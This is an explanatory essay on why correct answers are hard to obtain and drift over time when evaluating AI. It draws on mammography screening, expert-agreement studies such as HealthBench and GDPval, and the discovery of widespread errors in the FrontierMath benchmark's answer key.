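# Ground truth and drift in evaluating AI on tasks whose correct answers are hard to obtain

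## Why some tasks have no ready answer to check against

Evaluating an AI system usually means comparing its outputs with answers people already accept as correct and reporting how often the two agree. This works well when those answers are easy to get and undisputed. But for much of the work people now give AI, only a few specialists know the answer, or it becomes known only years later, or it depends on a standard that reasonable people disagree about. An evaluation can also go out of date because the cases change, their correct answers change, or a company replaces the system but keeps its name. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists both missing answers and change over time among the barriers to checking AI once it is in use.

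AI reading of mammograms is an example of almost all of this. A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes offer it to women without symptoms to find cancer early. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which tested a Google system in British screening services, describes the usual arrangement outside the United States. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This is a form of adjudication, which means settling a disagreement between experts by discussion or by a further, usually more senior, judge. An AI reader scores each examination for how suspicious it looks, and people choose the threshold that turns the score into a decision on whether to recall the woman.

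### The correct answer and the recorded one

To score an AI that reads mammograms, evaluators gather old mammograms with recorded outcomes. They run the system on them and count how often its decision matches the record, separately for women with cancer and women without. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes the same method for fraud detection. Analysts label a set of transactions as fraudulent or not, and evaluators then test models against those labels instead of consulting the analysts each time.

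The correct answer for a case is the one that is in fact right, whether or not anyone knows it. For a mammogram, it is whether the woman had breast cancer on the day of the X-ray. The reference answer, or label, is the one the evaluator has recorded and scores the system against. People call a set of reference answers "ground truth" when they treat it as correct. The reference answers of a fixed test, or benchmark, make up its answer key.

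The reference answer can easily differ from the correct one. In the Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) labelled a mammogram as cancer if a laboratory confirmed a malignancy at screening or before the next screening within 24 months, and as clear if the woman stayed free of cancer for that time. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months, because Britain screens every three years and appointments can be delayed. A woman whose tumour is found after 30 months therefore counts as healthy under the Danish rule and ill under the British one. Some evaluations, according to the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, count only the cancers found at screening. The same AI reader can get a different error rate under each rule. None of the rules guarantees the correct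 answer because, as Elhakim and colleagues point out, a cancer can be present long before anyone diagnoses it.

The term "ground truth" has been used since the 1960s in remote sensing, where it meant a measurement at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of data from a distance. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), who give this history in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth in machine learning by deciding whose knowledge counts and which categories to use, and that they could have constructed it differently. That seems clearly right about categories and cut-off dates. There is less room for choice in judging a tumour under a microscope, although *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that pathologists, too, differ considerably on some diagnoses. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* keeps "gold standard" for the most accurate information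 available, which in cancer diagnosis takes long follow-up and molecular tests, and explains that people often use "ground truth" as a substitute because the gold standard is so expensive.

### Why hard tasks and missing answers go together

Reference answers are often hard to obtain for the same reason that people turn to AI. Huyen observes that people often use AI because experts cost too much, take too long or are unavailable, and those same experts would have to write the reference answers. Elhakim and colleagues report that the Danish Health Authority recommended replacing the first of the two mammogram readers with AI, if AI proved efficient, because the country is short of breast radiologists. Labelling images to test the AI also takes up radiologists' time.

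Test-makers also end up with answers that are hard to check, because they have to keep making benchmarks harder. A benchmark can separate good systems from better ones only while they still get some questions wrong, and Huyen gives examples of how briefly that lasts. GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, stopped being useful for this within a year and gave way to SuperGLUE. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge from 2020, had largely given way to MMLU-Pro by 2024. Making a replacement harder generally means choosing questions that fewer people can answer, so fewer people can notice a mistake in the answer key. Huyen points out that most people can tell when a first grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics.

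### Five causes

Some answers require rare expertise. Reading a mammogram takes a trained specialist, and *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* describes a lack of breast radiologists as a problem in several European countries. An evaluator who cannot find such a specialist cannot tell whether a confident reading is correct.

Other answers need a test that is expensive or invasive. A biopsy, which takes a small sample of tissue, can settle whether a suspicious patch is cancer. *Your guide to NHS breast screening* explains that about 4 women in every 100 go on to further tests, which may include a biopsy. Doctors would not biopsy the other 96 just to obtain reference answers. Statisticians call the result selective labels, meaning reference answers that exist only for cases where an earlier decision revealed the outcome.

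Some correct answers also take time to emerge. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening and before the next appointment. Until it does, an AI reader that missed it appears to have been right. Evaluators who cannot wait use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest. For instance, they might score the AI against the human readers' decision to recall a woman rather than against whether she has cancer.

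A harder problem arises when the right answer depends on what would have happened under a different decision. Breast screening finds some real cancers that grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, which Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS breast screening programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis* calls "overdiagnosis". Whether finding a tumour helped the woman depends on how it would have behaved if left untreated. Doctors treat it because nobody can tell at diagnosis whether it is one of these slow-growing cancers or a dangerous one. After treatment, nobody can find out how it would have behaved, however much time or money they spend.

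Finally, people may have all the facts and still disagree about what counts as right. For example, if two readers pass a mammogram as clear and the woman has cancer a year later, people may disagree about whether the readers made an error. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed such images and sorted them by how much had been visible, from plain misses through faint signs to images they judged truly negative. Someone who wants as few cancers as possible to slip through may count it as an error if an AI reader passes any of these images as clear. Someone asking whether the AI performed as well as a competent radiologist would count only the plain misses, and perhaps some of the faint signs. More facts about the tumour would not settle which of them is right. In *When Truth Is Undefined*, a talk on language models in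 commercial use, Vinay describes a related problem, in which several answers may be valid but benchmarks treat only one as correct.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a framework from Australia's national science agency for comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace. It divides these tasks differently, into those where the ground truth is unknowable, delayed, expensive or withheld. "Delayed" matches a category in the list above, and the example given is a supplier whose fraud surfaces years after approval. "Expensive" covers both rare expertise and costly tests. Chen and colleagues say that three specialists could reach a very reliable judgment of a research paper by spending five hours each on it, but that no one could do this for every submission. Rare expertise and costly tests seem worth separating, because a larger budget buys more laboratory tests but does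 not quickly produce more specialists.

Their "unknowable" category includes answers that depend on another decision. In bail cases, for example, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The category also includes harm too diffuse to trace, such as the social damage from a chatbot that scores well on a test for toxic language. "Withheld" matches none of the five causes. It describes an answer that an organisation could easily obtain but does not collect or disclose, as when a screening service keeps its cancer outcomes from the people testing the AI. A contract or a law would do more about this than a cleverer method, because the obstacle lies with the institution.

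The four situations leave out disagreement about the standard, even though the framework's own worked example involves it. In that example, two people score each application to an organisation from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in when their totals are too far apart. Chen and colleagues say that no ground truth exists to show whether the past scores were correct. Delay and expense do not explain its absence, and "unknowable" fits only loosely, because it suggests that a correct score exists but cannot be found.

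### The circle

Checking a system seems to require a source more reliable than the system. If such a source were cheap and always available, people would use it instead. Huyen compares the evaluator to a student who has to evaluate the teacher's solution. Högberg and colleagues call it a conundrum that developers train and test AI on human answers while aiming to surpass the humans who gave them.

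In a hypothetical case, a panel of radiologists labels 100 mammograms and gets 5 wrong. Scored against those labels, an AI reader that gets all 100 right appears to make 5 errors, while one that copies the panel appears to make none. The worse reader ranks first, and no one could tell from the scores alone. Five bad labels hardly mattered when AI readers made 30 mistakes in 100, but they matter more as the readers improve.

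Using an AI judge, an AI model that grades the output of another, saves time and money but does not remove the need for reference answers. If such a judge graded written reports on mammograms, for example, someone would still need reference answers to find out how well it graded them.

However, a checker does not have to be more capable than what it checks. A biopsy is more reliable than any mammogram reader about the spot it samples. Waiting can also reveal the answer, which takes no skill. Some work is easier to check than to do. Huyen's standard example is computer code, which anyone can run to see whether it gives the expected result. Chen and colleagues ask only whether the new system is riskier than the old one, leaving open how good either is. None of these methods works for every task. To check a fluent summary of a book, for example, a person may have to read the book.

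### Drift

The cases, the right answers and the system have so far been treated as fixed, but they change in use. Drift is change over time in any of the three. Writers on the subject distinguish several kinds, and an evaluator who confuses them will choose the wrong fix.

Input shift, also called covariate shift, is a change in the mix of cases while the right answer for each kind of case stays the same. For example, a hospital buys a new mammography machine whose images differ in ways that affect the AI's scores, but what counts as a tumour does not change. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* is about whether each type of machine needs its own threshold. Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, while the cases that share an answer look the same as before. For example, cancer becomes more common among the women who attend screening, but cancers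 look the same on the X-ray.

In concept drift, the correct answer changes for the same input. Elhakim and colleagues counted ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts) as cancer. If doctors stopped counting it as cancer, an image that the AI was right to flag one year would be a false alarm the next. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of drift to adapt to, because the link between input and answer is what a model learns.

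Real cases are messier than these definitions. Kelly and colleagues used their AI reader on patients eight years after the date of the images used to set its threshold. They name new machines and a changed mix of cases as sources of drift, and add that the human readers had changed their habits too. This means that when an AI is measured against people, the standard of comparison also drifts.

The system can also change. An organisation reaches a provider-served model through a name or an interface, while another company runs and changes it. A screening service that sends its images to such a model might get a different reading in June than it would have in May, even if its machines and patients were the same.

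A prediction can also affect the outcome it predicts by influencing people's decisions, which is called performativity. For example, an AI reader flags a mammogram, and the flag leads to a biopsy, which finds a slow-growing cancer that would otherwise never have been noticed. The record now shows a cancer, so the flag counts as correct, partly because it prompted the biopsy.

Drift would be less of a problem if new reference answers arrived every week. With a 39-month wait, a hospital may have replaced an AI reader before the answers needed to judge it arrive, so evaluators have to look for signs of trouble in data that is available sooner.

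### Audits and monitoring

Auditing and monitoring both respond to this problem, and people often confuse them. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. They count auditors as independent if they are separate from the team that built the system, even if they work at the same company. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) adopts this definition in a study of forensic software and warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit gives a system credibility it does not deserve. An audit also describes a system at a particular time, which matters for drift. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more loosely, for any type of measurement of a system after it has gone into use, whether continuous or not. Monitoring need not involve an outsider or hold anybody to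 account.

An outside team auditing the AI reader might find that the version used in a given year met, or failed to meet, a published standard for cancers found and healthy women recalled. Kelly and colleagues monitored the AI during their trial in London. Two weeks in, before any cancer outcomes were available, they saw that the AI would have recalled more women than they had planned for, and they moved the threshold.

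The border between auditing and monitoring is not sharp. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the companies that build the most advanced models, defines levels of assurance ranging from audits of a fixed period to continuous verification. At the highest level, audits are as frequent as monitoring, but they still differ from it because an outsider does the checking and the company has to answer for the result.

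## How experts' judgments become reference answers

An audit needs reference answers, and for hard tasks evaluators usually get them by asking experts. The evaluators choose the categories, pick the experts and decide what evidence they will see. They then collect the experts' judgments, measure how much they agree and merge them into one answer per case. Doing any of these steps differently can change a system's score even if the system stays the same.

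### Choosing the categories, the evidence and the experts

Högberg and colleagues describe a project in which investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and the model got 74% right. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types, trained a new model and got 92%. Broader categories leave fewer ways to be wrong, so the higher score doesn't show that the second model is better. Whether 5 types are enough depends on which terrains the people choosing a rover's landing site need to tell apart.

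Merging categories can also hide doubt. Machine-learning researchers have long used a dataset of mushrooms that takes its labels from a field guide. The dataset's compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, which is a safe choice for people deciding what to eat. But the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms these were. If a model correctly called one of them edible, it would be marked wrong, and nobody could tell from the dataset that the mushroom's edibility had been unknown.

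Experts who label cases often see less than they would at work. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, point out that a doctor would usually question the patient or order more tests, while doctors who label cases for an AI dataset must work with very little information. Evaluators have a reason to limit what the experts see, since comparing them with an AI seems fairer if both see the same image. But this makes the answer key worse than the one the same experts could have produced with the full record.

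Högberg (2025), in *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, interviewed 15 researchers who develop AI for medicine and found that they judged reference answers by the age and technical quality of the data as well as by the experts' competence. Some developers may prefer labels from elite hospitals. An AI that scores well against those labels has learned to read images as experts at elite hospitals do, which might not suit the hospital that buys it.

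### Measuring agreement

The experts normally judge each case separately at first. If they conferred, their agreement might only show that one of them was persuasive. Suppose, for example, that two radiologists each read the same 100 mammograms and decide which women to recall:

| | B recalls | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A recalls** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A clears** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

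They agree on 90 women out of 100, but because both clear nearly everyone, they would agree on most women even if they ignored the images. If each recalled 10 women at random, both would recall a given woman 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would clear her 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa, the most common statistic for two raters, corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, Po, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, Pe, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

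κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Here 0.44 seems a fairer description than 90%, because the radiologists agreed on recalling only 5 of the 15 women whom at least one of them wanted to recall.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the radiologists had both recalled 45 women, both cleared 45 and disagreed on 10, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would now be 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. Comparing kappas from datasets with different mixes of cases is therefore risky.

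Low agreement is common in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though clinicians had structured criteria. It also cites a study of pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice. On atypia, a borderline finding between normal tissue and cancer, they matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

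None of this measures accuracy directly. Two radiologists who learned to ignore the same faint sign will miss the same cancers and still have a high kappa. Disagreement is more informative, at least when only one answer can be right. One of the radiologists must be wrong about each of the 10 women on whom they disagreed, so they made at least 10 errors between them.

### What each merging rule discards

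Taking a majority vote is the simplest way to merge experts' judgments. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But errors often aren't independent. For example, if a tumour doesn't show up in an image, all three experts will probably miss it.

A majority vote discards the margin and the minority opinion, so a 2–1 split looks the same as a unanimous verdict. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of counting and classifying bone marrow cells under a microscope, where trained readers disagree enough to change some patients' diagnoses. It argues that 94% accuracy against a majority label doesn't mean the system matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

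Omitting how far experts agreed can also distort comparisons between AI and people. Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, sorted skin cases by how far a panel of three dermatologists agreed. In one set of patients, when the panel was unanimous, the AI's top three guesses included the reference answer 82% of the time, against 92% for dermatologists. When all three panel members disagreed, the figures were 63% and 62%. In another set, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 percentage points to 11. The AI may do relatively better on hard cases, or the reference answers for those cases may be too unreliable to show the dermatologists' skill.

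Averaging suits answers that are numbers. If one radiologist estimates a child's bone age at 10 years and another at 12, the average is 11. Averaging makes sense if both were estimating the same quantity and their errors were random. It makes less sense if they used different methods, because 11 may not be the right answer under either method. Averaging also discards the spread, so 10 and 12 give the same label as 11 and 11.

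Adjudication can correct simple oversights, as when one reader points out a spot that the others missed. But the final label usually doesn't include the first opinions or the reasons for changing them, so nobody can tell later whether the readers followed the best argument or the most senior person. Discussion also can't add information that the image lacks.

When experts draw outlines instead of choosing labels, there are more ways to combine their judgments. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) lists keeping every pixel that any expert included, keeping only those that all of them included, and taking a majority vote on each pixel. An AI that draws tight outlines will do better if the reference keeps only the pixels all experts included than if it keeps every pixel any expert included. Other methods weight each expert by their estimated reliability, which requires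 a statistical model of the raters.

Whether labels come from one expert or a consensus matters for training as well as for scoring. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) trained the same AI tool twice, once on a single dermatologist's labels and once on a consensus. The two versions found the same visual patterns in only 55.5% of test images. The tool was 96.7% accurate at judging whether a growth was basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, but 82% accurate at identifying the patterns.

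Evaluators can also record experts' differing judgments without merging them into one answer. *The problem with the ‘truth’* proposes this for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Scans, surgery and laboratory examination of tissue often lead to different conclusions about the disease. If three radiologists interpret a sign differently, the label could record the distribution of their opinions instead of a forced yes or no.

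Stutz and colleagues measured how much uncertainty is lost when an image of a skin condition is given a single label. Dermatologists had given each case a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The usual method combines these lists into one ranking and treats the top condition as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many combined rankings that were plausible given the lists, and counted how often the same condition came top. A condition that comes top in 99 rankings out of 100 is a fairly secure label, but if it comes top in only 55, recording it as the truth ignores a lot of uncertainty.

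The dermatology study found substantial doubt about the correct answers in a large portion of the dataset, and concluded that the usual method of turning experts' judgments into reference answers severely overestimates how well AI performs. The AI's measured accuracy also changed by several percentage points depending on how reliable the researchers assumed the dermatologists to be, enough to affect which model an evaluator picks. The researchers had no firm way to set that assumption, so they had to try a range of values.

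### Five tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, watched people run into these problems while deciding whether to use AI. From January to November 2019 they studied the radiology department of a major US hospital they call Urbanside. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The department evaluated five tools from start to finish in that time.

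All five tools had high reported accuracy. For most, this was measured by AUC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.0. The brain tumour tool had a similar score for how well its outlines matched the experts'. Before adopting any of them, the managers ran pilot studies on their own patients, for which they needed their own reference answers.

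| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' reference answers | Hospital's reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimates bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
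| Finds cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |
| Puts urgent chest X-rays first | 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 diseases | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Classifies breast lumps on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after one year | Biopsy or three-month follow-up for some, one radiologist's judgment for most |

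For the chest tool, the managers also reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients would move ahead in the queue. Like the Mars investigators, they chose a category to suit the task.

None of the five tools met expectations. One manager who saw the brain tumour tool's outlines complained that "it takes half the scalp with it". The managers found several reasons. The brain tumour tool was trained on clean research images, unlike the hospital's. The bone age tool's developers might have used a different standard from the one Urbanside's radiologists had learned. The ultrasound tool received only two cropped images and no information about the patient. Radiologists who labelled cases for the mammogram tool hadn't looked at the women's earlier images, which would count as malpractice in clinical care.

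Then the managers began to doubt their own reference answers. When they put one of their tumour outlines on the screen, they found patchy areas in the middle of it and learned that each of them would have drawn it differently. A manager working on the bone age tool said she had "no idea how good" the department's experts were.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge that someone can write down as an output, such as "malignant" or "11 years". Know-how is the practised skill by which experts reach an output they are willing to act on, for example by comparing earlier scans, ordering another kind of image or asking a colleague. Reference answers contain only know-what. Experts' opinions are often uncertain, and experts use know-how to cope with that uncertainty. A tool that learns only from their opinions therefore inherits the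 uncertainty without the skill to deal with it.

The explanation is persuasive, but the pilots don't rule out others. For both breast tools, the hospital mostly compared the AI with one radiologist's judgment, which is a weaker reference than the biopsies the developers had used. Some of the AI's apparent errors may therefore have been the radiologist's. One manager said that the model was wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others. Part of the know-how was simply information the AI lacked, such as earlier scans and the patient's history. A system that received this information would avoid some of these complaints, though evaluators would still need better labels to show the improvement.

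Three of the five tools went forward anyway. The managers could tolerate false alarms from the chest tool because radiologists would still read every X-ray. They liked the bone age and brain tumour tools partly because the existing methods were so unsatisfactory; one manager said almost anything would be an improvement for the tumours. The future of the two breast tools was less clear, even though breast cancer was the one area where the hospital could have obtained good reference answers with enough time and money.

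### Agreement on open-ended professional work

A diagnosis is a short answer, but AI systems now also write legal advice, business plans and medical explanations, where two good answers to the same question can look quite different.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested AI on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and a task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation then compared an AI's work with a human's without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour. The experts gave a score of 1 if they preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The study measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores.

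On the 220 tasks in the public set, agreement averaged 71%. Two graders choosing at random would average 50% if they picked between win and loss, and about 56% if they could also pick a tie, so the experts shared a standard only loosely. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa, which they considered less suitable for ordered scores like these, although weighted versions exist for such scores. They found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. This suggests that expert verdicts become less dependable as AI approaches expert level, when evaluators most need them.

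Borgohain and Mariathas studied why experts disagree by analysing 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, an OpenAI test of medical advice. Each physician decided whether an AI's response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and because nearly all cases had exactly two graders, there was usually no majority to settle the disagreement.

Differences in how harshly physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient graders would reduce that variation very little. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance.

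Another group of physicians had already sorted some of the conversations by the uncertainty they saw in them. Graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases where these physicians saw no uncertainty and in 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer, but in 28.0% where the conversation lacked information or was unclear. Test-makers could reduce some of that disagreement by writing fuller questions, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No grader scored the same case twice, so it is impossible to say how much of the remaining variation came from carelessness and how much from settled differences of opinion.

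Low agreement on single answers doesn't prevent reliable rankings. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks based on cases they knew, such as a staffing decision in Germany that has to go through a works council. Two experts graded every answer from six AI models, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. When the two ranked the six answers to a task by preference, their rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.34 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), so they put roughly two thirds of the pairs of answers in the same order.

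Over the whole set, though, the ranking of the models was clear, and Arnal and colleagues calculate that about 150 tasks would have been enough to establish it. Averaging over many tasks cancels out individual experts' quirks but not the biases they share, and it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether one particular answer was acceptable.

Agreement was somewhat better, at 0.43, when the rankings came from a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements that each task's author had written. This is consistent with vague standards causing some of the disagreement, but the graders may also have agreed more because one person had already decided what a good answer must contain.

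### Is disagreement error, or is the answer a construction?

One view is that expert disagreement is mostly error about a matter of fact. A patient either has a disease or doesn't, and experts' judgments are imperfect measurements of that fact. With more experts, better training and fuller information, those judgments should converge on the truth. Researchers have developed many methods for handling "label noise" based on this view. The HealthBench result on missing information fits it, and so do the pathologists who contradicted their own earlier readings, since they had presumably not changed their minds about what atypia is.

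Högberg and colleagues take the other view, that every ground truth is a construction. They draw on the sociologist Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months working with AI teams. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary". On this view, a dataset free of the experts' slips would still reflect the choices made in building it.

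In a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if one image showed the spot without it and a later image showed it there. Some new craters were therefore labelled as not fresh because nobody had photographed the spot before they formed, and more careful labelling wouldn't have prevented these errors.

Högberg and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that datasets simply record natural facts as well as anyone can. They reply that different choices would have produced a different dataset. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the alternatives would have been equally correct. Their argument supports very well the claim that reference answers depend on people's choices, but it supports less well the same claim about correct answers. For example, a mushroom's label may depend on the field guide, but whether the mushroom is poisonous does not.

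Another objection treats the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor that records neutrally. The reply is that experts disagree with one another and with themselves, and that crowds of non-experts vary too. This shows that experts aren't oracles, but disagreement alone doesn't rule out the sensor view, because faulty sensors would also disagree.

They also accept that more data, or more kinds of data, might help models work in more settings, but say that no amount of data removes the choices. They answer the complaint that documenting every choice is too much work by saying that people need the documentation to use the labels properly. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing a model's results on each. People who believe in a single underlying fact also have reason to do this, because the comparison shows how much a score depends on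 choices they might have got wrong.

A check that doesn't rely on the same kind of opinion would help to decide between the views in a given case. Such checks exist for cancer on a mammogram. Lebovitz and colleagues cite an estimate that radiologists in the US miss up to 12% of breast cancers at the first mammogram. That estimate is possible only because biopsies and later diagnoses show that some of the radiologists' opinions were wrong, so it makes sense to treat disagreement between radiologists as error and try to reduce it. In borderline cases, however, experts' judgments still partly construct the answer. Pathologists agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies in another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, but on only 48% of those with atypia, where the line between categories is partly a convention.

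Further tests do little to settle a child's bone age. A radiologist estimates it by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with an atlas of images and picking the closest match, but hospitals use different atlases and methods. If two radiologists use the same atlas and one says 10 years while the other says 12, they may well have made ordinary errors, and averaging their estimates could help. If they differ because they used different atlases, it isn't clear what either got wrong. Researchers could test which atlas better predicts adult height, but they would then be choosing a new standard for bone age rather than discovering the existing one.

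Open-ended professional work contains both kinds of question, often in the same document. For example, a lawyer can check whether a plan for a German company follows the law on works councils, but whether the plan is concise enough for an executive depends on that executive's preferences.

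## Wrong answers in the keys of very hard tests

Benchmark designers like questions with a single right answer because they avoid the differences of taste that divide experts over legal advice or business plans, and because a computer can mark the responses. But someone still has to work out and record each answer, and on very hard questions experts make mistakes more often than the designers expected.

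### Writing and reviewing FrontierMath

The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote hundreds of original problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Each answer had to be something a computer could check, such as a large whole number or a matrix, and a model had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer matches the key and none otherwise, whatever its reasoning. A model that solves a problem correctly therefore scores zero if the key is wrong.

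Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate in ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, and planned to lower their own error rate with more reviews and bounties for reporting errors.

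Few people can review such problems. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said the ones he saw "looked like things I had no idea how to solve". Another Fields medallist, Terence Tao, thought that solving them without a real expert in the area would take something like a graduate student in a related field, an AI and a lot of algebra software. A reviewer who solves a problem from scratch needs as long as any other solver. Reading the author's solution is quicker, but the reviewer may then repeat the author's mistake.

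Secrecy further reduces the number of people who can check the problems. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, since models could learn the answers to the rest if they were public. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the main set, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Even published problems may go unchecked. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula, which apparently nobody had reported. The problem's author agreed about the formula but thought it too strong to call the whole problem nonsense.

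### From 1 problem in 20 to 42%

In October 2025 Epoch AI still thought errors in FrontierMath were rare. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives 7% as the estimated error rate at the benchmark's release and mentions known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. It assumes 10% to be cautious. Models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and the trend suggested that unlimited attempts would raise this to 70% at most. Subtracting 10 percentage points for errors from the remaining 30% left about 20% of the problems beyond the reach of the models of the time.

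The problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level in Tiers 1 to 3, and Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics. By 11 May 2026, according to a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. It released a corrected version on 12 June.

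| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The review found errors in 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. The rate was 38% for the research-level problems in Tier 4 and 43% for the easier tiers. But Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others, which may mean that the hardest problems are the hardest to repair.

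If the 5% from the early second reviews and the 42% from the audit counted the same kind of error, the second reviewers noticed only about one error in eight. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI added problems between the two and the reviews may have used different thresholds for what to correct. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A second review counts only the errors the reviewer spots, so it gives a minimum for the error rate.

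The audit also casts doubt on the October 2025 analysis's conclusion about what AI couldn't do, which depended heavily on the assumption that few problems were wrong. In Tiers 1 to 3, 57% of the problems had no errors, and at least one model had solved the same share. If models could earn points only on sound problems, they had already solved nearly all of them, and the 20% supposedly out of reach were mostly flawed problems. This probably oversimplifies, since a model could sometimes reach the recorded answer despite an error in the question.

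After the correction, all models' scores rose and the rankings stayed similar, as expected if the errors had lowered each score by about the same proportion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. A few months earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had set records of 50% and 38% on the old version. Much of that difference comes from a better model, but these scores alone don't show how much comes from the corrected key.

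The highest published Tier 4 score since then is the 97.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the model's answers matched the key on 40 of them. At most one answer in the key can therefore be wrong, unless the model made the same mistake as the mathematicians.

### Humanity's Last Exam

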